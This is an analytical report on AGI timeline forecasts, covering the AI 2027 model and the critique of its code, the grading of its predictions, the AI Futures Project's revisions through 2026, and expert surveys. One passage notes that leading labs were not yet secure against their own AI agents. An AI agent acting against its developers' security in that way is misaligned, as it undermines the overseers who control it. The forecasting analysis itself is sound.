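Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years to the forecast if growth is steady at 4.5 months per doubling, but only about eight months if growth accelerates. How good an AI must be to replace a company's programmers is one of the hardest questions in the forecast, but the answer matters little if growth accelerates.

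The model then added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up research along the way. The second adjustment applied to every version, so even the "steady" curve eventually accelerated.

The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with an estimate of when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. It then adds the time needed for the time horizon to grow until AI can reliably do well-specified software projects that take a person weeks. Finally, it adds the estimated time to close each remaining gap between such projects and the real job, such as the size and complexity of a company's code. Under the central estimates, closing these remaining gaps takes about two years before any allowance for faster research.

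The authors' medians for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, while FutureSearch, a forecasting group that supplied its own estimates for the model, got 2032. Lifland's version of the model gave December 2028, but he kept his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

### A physicist checks the code

The model did contain mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most thorough criticism of it, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal points out that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after a fixed time. All the doublings together can never take more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's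 most likely date was still in 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

The forecasters had given no range for the 10% figure, on which the whole result depends, and little reason for choosing it. METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the figure. titotal showed this by fitting two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

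Running the model backwards revealed another problem. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 in 2025 but by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made progress 3% to 30% faster in those years.

This was a bug. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project explains that the program took the geometric mean of the wrong quantities. Lifland expected the factor to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the code set it to √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. He had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Correcting this one line pushed the median date back by nine months.

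For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the supplement showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand. The curve gave early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that he had adjusted the result by judgement and should have made this clearer. Using judgement is acceptable, but the curve would have led readers to think the forecast rested on more data than it did.

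The team had also circulated a graph that showed METR's results beside a rising line, which people took for the model's prediction. Lifland confirmed that the line did not come from the model, and the team apologised.

#### Whether growth must speed up

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, but defended accelerating growth and said it should have assigned this a probability above 45%. The project's main argument is that a superintelligent coder could do any task a human coder can, however long it takes a person, so its time horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't keep doubling at a constant rate until they do.

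Another argument is that very long projects mostly require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, whether they take one year or two, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that has learned to manage a year's work might therefore need to learn little more to manage two years' work. titotal doubts this because there are many more tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones.

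The first argument is good evidence that growth speeds up eventually, but the forecast for 2027 depended on it speeding up from 2025. According to the *Response*, Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling separately, he found that the curve rose too fast at short horizons. Titotal was closer to right about the early part of the curve, though not necessarily about the later part.

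The team's better answer to the nanosecond test was that if each doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Changing only the horizon therefore gives the model a combination of inputs that nobody considers realistic.

Together, all the corrections, including some from another reviewer and the team, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A 30% chance still justifies inexpensive preparation, but the drop weakens the case for a crash programme.

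The two sides also disagree about what such a model is for. In titotal's view, nobody should make important decisions based on a model with so little support from data, and people should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project accepts the advice about plans but replies that ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. One commenter on the original exchange said that when well-informed people make a forecast and then find equations to match their intuitions, the result is worth something but is a different kind of evidence from the extension of a measured trend.

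### What Vance said

The scenario's most prominent reader in government was probably Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later he published one with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, in which he mentioned that his previous guest had made "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". Vance later replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

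Vance did not name the paper or its authors, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*. He also didn't endorse it. When Douthat suggested that he was predicting relatively slow change, Vance agreed. He expected AI to make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers, and hoped it would not put three million truck drivers out of work. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. He also said people could wake up "very soon" in a world without any cybersecurity.

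Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. OpenBrain's leaders face the same dilemma when the story splits, but American officials had worried about racing China long before Kokotajlo wrote about it. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz treats the answer as an opening bid from someone who might accept a pause if China did too. This reading is generous, since Vance said China might refuse but did not say what he would do if it agreed.

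The interview shows that the scenario reached the vice president within seven weeks, but not that it changed a decision or even Vance's opinion about the speed of AI. Evidence of influence would be a budget, an order or a contingency plan that relied on the scenario's dates, and Vance mentioned none. The team also gave a talk at the Federation of American Scientists, which is a sign of attention in policy circles but not of an effect on policy.

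### The first grading

*AI 2027* is one of the few AGI forecasts with enough short-term predictions to check before the main date arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it themselves in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

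A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long. A simple way to calculate the pace for a single prediction is to divide the time something took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace was about a third.

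Other measures gave very different results:

- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The authors had expected it to rise from 72% to 85%.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, but the team thought no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.
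- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas OpenBrain led by three to nine months.

The worst result was for the speed-up that AI gives to research on algorithms, which came out at about 17% of the predicted pace. Most of the shortfall arose because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, partly in response to a METR trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI became more useful during the year, but from this lower starting point, so the team's estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the beginning.

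Growth in time horizons was either on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which line counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the line on the mistakenly drawn graph.

#### One set of results, several averages

The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the team combined the results. The team graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives between 58% and 66%.

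A rough calculation shows why the results differ. If all seven predictions about computing power were exactly on schedule, the other eight would need to average 53% to produce an overall mean of 75%. If those eight fell evenly into four categories, computing power would be one category out of five, and the average across categories would be (100% + 4 × 53%) ÷ 5, or about 62%.

The team preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and measures of ability bear on this more directly. That is sensible, and the choice made their own predictions look worse. But a reader who cares about datacentre construction could reasonably prefer the higher figure.

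In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project thought this slightly too early because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will be late by the same proportion. But the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI accelerating its own development. A forecaster could be right about every datacentre and benchmark in 2025 and still be wrong about the intelligence explosion, or could expect too much progress in 2025 and too little afterwards.

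### The second grading, and the end of 2026

When the team graded the scenario again in August 2026, it estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The team revised its full forecasts at the same time, and these also draw on a newer model.

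The improvement from 65% does not by itself show that AI sped up, because the team had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025. Removing the SWE-bench result would tend to raise the average, while removing computing predictions that were on schedule would tend to lower it. The team also began grading its estimates of the research speed-up separately for public models and companies' internal models. A fair comparison would use the same predictions and averaging method for both dates.

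AI 2027's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up very well. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was also close. Epoch AI's capability index put the gap at about four months, although the AI 2027 team suspected it was wider. Revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since February.

The section on mid-2026 was much less accurate. As far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI companies into a national project. The predicted merger was a political decision rather than a technical trend, and much of the later plot depends on it. Without a central Chinese project, the White House has less reason to fear losing a two-month lead and a weaker case for using emergency powers.

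Security at the American companies was also worse than in the scenario, where OpenBrain could by this point resist cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The team doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents, though protection of the model weights alone may have been better. Weaker security makes the theft described in the scenario easier, so the risk to national security is greater than the team expected.

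The team called its prediction about public attention its biggest error. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase in how important people considered AI. The team thought AI had plainly become a bigger public issue over the year and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

One prediction now due is that by the end of 2026 AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast, which would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast ((1.9 + 1) ÷ 2). METR's November figures for Anthropic are 1.9 times the old rate of progress with AI and about 1.2 times without it, which implies that AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Toby Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration would give about 1.3 if AI's share of it were the same. This measure, which had looked worst in February, may have caught up with the scenario, at least at Anthropic.

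Time horizons appear to be about a year behind the scenario. In a typical run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours in April, nearly five doublings short. At four months per doubling, AI would reach 120 hours around December 2027.

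## The AI Futures Model: how the same authors moved their dates

The AI Futures Project has published four sets of revised dates since *AI 2027*. Its forecasters moved their medians later at the end of 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. Brendan Halstead, who helps build the group's model, first gave his own forecast in August.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
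|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | New ways to estimate the date |
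| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The table understates how far the dates moved because it compares forecasts for different milestones. An Automated Coder is slightly easier to build than a superhuman coder, so the dates slipped in 2025 by more than the table shows. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than either, so the dates also came forward in November by more than the table shows.

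### How the model works

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates AI progress from the present to superintelligence as a loop:

1. Effective compute grows as companies buy chips and improve their algorithms, and it determines how capable the best AI is.
2. A more capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, so the company can set up experiments faster.
3. It also has better "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
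4. More experiments and better taste improve the algorithms faster, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

The loop slows when experiments have to wait for chips and as ideas get harder to find. Once AI has taken over the research, the outcome depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, while better taste doubles the rate at which the company produces that effort. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last (1.5 ÷ 2), and progress keeps accelerating. If the two numbers were swapped, each doubling would take a third longer than the last, and the company would need more chips to keep up its pace.

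Nobody has measured these quantities well, so the simulations end very differently. Some reach superintelligence within months of automating research, while in others the acceleration fades. With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

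### Later in December, earlier in April

The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The AI Futures Project attributes this change more to better modelling than to new evidence, and mainly to how the new model handles AI's contribution to research. The old model had overestimated how much AI would help researchers before it could automate their coding.

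Lifland's median moved less than the model's, from 2030 to mid-2032, because he had never fully trusted the old result. He soon revised his median to early 2032. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured an earlier date than the new model gave, but he mostly deferred to the model.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years to a "doom timeline" and quoted Kokotajlo's correct observation that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Most of the delay came from correcting the forecasters' model, but a reader could easily conclude that it came from disappointing AI progress.

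Events played a much larger part in the April 2026 change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's revised test and results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one. Outside the benchmarks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

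Extrapolating at a constant doubling rate gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is 13.7 doublings short of three working years, which would take 75 months at the old rate and 55 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the wait to 48 months. About three-quarters of the total reduction comes from the faster trend, and a quarter from the lower requirement, which reflects his opinion of one model. The full model gives earlier dates because its growth speeds up.

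In February, METR described a deeper problem with time horizons in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One input, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR doubted that anyone could determine it from time horizons. METR suggested measuring uplift directly. One of the forecasters agreed in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that a solid trend in coding uplift would be much better evidence than METR's time-horizon graph.

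### Extrapolating coding uplift

The August update made uplift the basis of the group's preferred method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding now (the current uplift), how quickly that benefit grows, and how large it will be when an Automated Coder arrives. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1.

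Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Successive doublings take uplift from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17, and another quarter of a doubling takes it to 20. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Doublings needed | Date |
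|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The threshold, which was a major problem with time horizons, has little effect on the date here. Raising it from 20 to the full model's central figure of 32 adds less than four months. The doubling time and the current uplift matter about equally, and each can move the date by more than a year and a half.

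The evidence for both is poor. The rapid growth comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit, meaning uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. But the surveys are not very comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model.

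METR's controlled study, published in February 2026, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting the calculation from 1.04 would delay the Automated Coder until spring 2030, but that date is too pessimistic because the models had improved by August.

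The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff affects the growth rate less than the level, because a constant bias cancels out. This is correct if staff always overstate the benefit by the same proportion. But if the first survey was accurate and the true figure in the second was 2 instead of 4, the benefit would have doubled twice rather than 3.6 times, and the doubling time would be a little over six months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied. His figure is therefore an informed judgement about weak data, and the date that depends on it is also weakly supported.

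Uplift is still an improvement on time horizons. The slowest growth in the table combined with the lowest starting point gives early 2031, and the fastest growth with the highest starting point gives May 2027. That range of less than four years is much narrower than METR's 21-year range from a single input, although it assumes that growth remains exponential.

#### The revenue method

The group's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the Automated Coder and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. If it were 100 times present revenue, getting there would take two years at tenfold annual growth. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used central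 estimates of five- to sevenfold a year, which would lengthen the time to about two and a half to three years.

Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability. A company can raise its revenue without building a better model, by moving chips from research to serving customers or by charging higher margins. Nobody knows how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, either.

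Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share a model of how computing power and algorithms grow. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple method's results before he set his uplift inputs.

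Kokotajlo's final median of November 2027 is six months earlier than the simple calculation gives, mostly because progress accelerates in the full model. He also moved it a month earlier because of the grading of *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

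### Quoting a date that assumes no slowdown

Unlike some of the earlier dates, the August dates all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, Halstead's median of January 2029 means an even chance of an Automated Coder by the end of the presidential term. An official who sees a one-in-four chance that regulation or caution at the companies would push it past that date would lower the estimate to about 38%.

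The condition also makes it harder to compare these dates with the earlier ones, because part of a change between April and August could come from a clearer question rather than a new opinion about AI.

It also makes the forecast harder to test. The group wants companies and governments to slow development. If they do, and no Automated Coder arrives by 2029, the forecasters could fairly say that their condition wasn't met. An official who uses the forecast to argue for a slowdown should therefore expect the date to pass without an Automated Coder if the policy works, and should decide in advance what other evidence would show that the slowdown was needed.

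### The jump in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gives TED-AI, the group's version of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

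The main reason is METR's study. Its overall estimate was that the pace had doubled, and the forecasters calculate from this that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. The chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

If METR is right, the model failed an important test within three months. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They based their new dates partly on simpler extrapolations. One assumes that research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, which gives July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report and gives the latest date, mid-2028. Of the new calculations, it is the closest to the August uplift method.

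They also reran the old model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. These gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is the least convincing of the results, because the filter discards nearly all the simulations and those that remain may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. Since the old model was badly wrong about the present, its most extreme runs are a doubtful basis for predicting the next few months.

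The new forecast also depends heavily on the factor of 1.7. If AI's share of the increase stays the same, the low and high ends of METR's range for the overall pace imply factors of 1.2 and 2.1. Outsiders can't narrow that range much without the evidence that Anthropic removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

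In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also thought the companies' own statements should have led many forecasters to make their changes months earlier.

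### FutureSearch's longer forecast

FutureSearch, which had supplied its own estimates for the *AI 2027* model, was slower to change its forecast. Its forecasters had expected a superhuman coder in 2032 because they thought research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention would slow progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts towards that date during 2025, then away from it in April 2026. The same month, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the group's date one year earlier, to 2031.

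FutureSearch was impressed by how closely some events resembled the *AI 2027* scenario; its reasons had little to do with measured progress in coding. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and its hacking ability had emerged as a side effect of learning to code, as in the scenario. The government had also clashed with Anthropic over safety. In February 2026, the defence secretary designated the whole company a "supply chain risk", a decision that a federal judge later blocked. The scenario has a narrower version of this clash, in which officials sideline people within OpenBrain who are sympathetic to AI safety.

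These parallels are a reason to take the scenario's account of politics and security more seriously, but they are little help in predicting when AI will replace programmers. A fight between the government and a leading company could even delay that. FutureSearch's 2031 and Kokotajlo's November 2027 also answer different questions, since FutureSearch allowed for government intervention and the AI Futures Project assumes there will be none. FutureSearch made its forecast seven months before METR's report, so it could not consider the evidence that changed Lifland's mind.

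### Responsiveness or instability

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. The AI Futures Project publishes its inputs, explains each revision and has moved its dates both earlier and later, which makes it easier to criticise than a group that keeps repeating one date. In April, before it adopted the uplift method, it said that uplift data could change its forecast.

A good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now. The group's three consecutive moves towards earlier dates in 2026 might mean that it was reacting too slowly, as Mowshowitz's criticism suggests. But three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way, so the pattern is weak evidence of a slow reaction.

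The reasons for the moves are more worrying than their number. The group rebuilt its model in December, changed its preferred method in August and found a serious error in its predictions in November. Its members also disagreed by about two years for most of 2026, although they used the same model and discussed the same evidence. In April, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research, then withdrew it after looking more closely and said his views were not very stable. Medians this unstable can't support a policy that makes sense if AI arrives in 2028 but not if it arrives in 2030.

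The early end of the forecasts changed less than the medians. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. In August 2026 he gave the same chance by June 2027, although his median had moved forward by two and a half years. An agency preparing for his 10% case would have kept the same deadline.

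## Surveys and forecasting panels

A government that does not want to rely on the AI Futures Project's three forecasters can use surveys, which ask hundreds or thousands of people when they expect artificial general intelligence and combine the answers. Averaging helps when people make independent mistakes, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. It does not correct mistakes that most respondents share or bias caused by the wording of the question.

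### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025), believe it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The survey's main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider only whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The milestone includes physical work, so it is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

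Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date may not match any respondent's own forecast. For example, if three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so another analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

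The form of the question mattered more. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and the others estimated the chance within a given number of years, such as 20. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so this should happen no later than the first milestone, but researchers have put it more than half a century later in every round of the survey. The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

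| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. If so, the later date reflects more thought about the obstacles, but it may also reflect too much attention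 to the hardest case.

An official could quote the same survey for a date within a normal career or for one in the next century, depending on whether they cite its forecast for tasks or for occupations. The two forecasts differ less at the early end, where the chance reaches 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

The AI Impacts survey gives only limited support to a rapid takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, where AI goes from human-level research to superintelligence in months. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was only 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years.

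#### Who answers

For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers by email. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may also be more likely to appear in such surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found similar response rates for most groups they compared, but they could not compare response rates by opinions that nobody had recorded in advance.

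The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so they predate *AI 2027* and almost everything METR has measured since. In a newer but much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, though just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The gap between these answers and 2042 is due partly to the passage of time and partly to a much easier definition.

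### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

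Wave 8 of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
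- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article instead mentions beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be harder. The longer version reads like a survey question and is probably what the panel saw.

The panellists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that it existed, and the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

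The median expert gives AGI an even chance by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people, but a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early.

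Answers to another question in the same wave suggest that the experts had not thought much about measured trends. They expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028 and the public in 2037. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight. Reaching eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling time of about 23 months, compared with METR's long-run figure of seven months. Experts might have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but it would have had to begin almost at once.

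It didn't. Experts had forecast that the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model, four hours, is less than half a doubling higher.)

#### How the panel's views moved

The institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 to see whether opinions had changed since summer 2025. The question uses Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity one of the century (8) and agriculture one of the millennium (9). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

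About three-quarters of these people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level even though the average rose. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later. They had been more cautious than the experts but had nearly caught up with them by then.

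#### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute corrected its report of a question from the first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the news site Aigazine then reported that experts gave rapid progress 23% odds.

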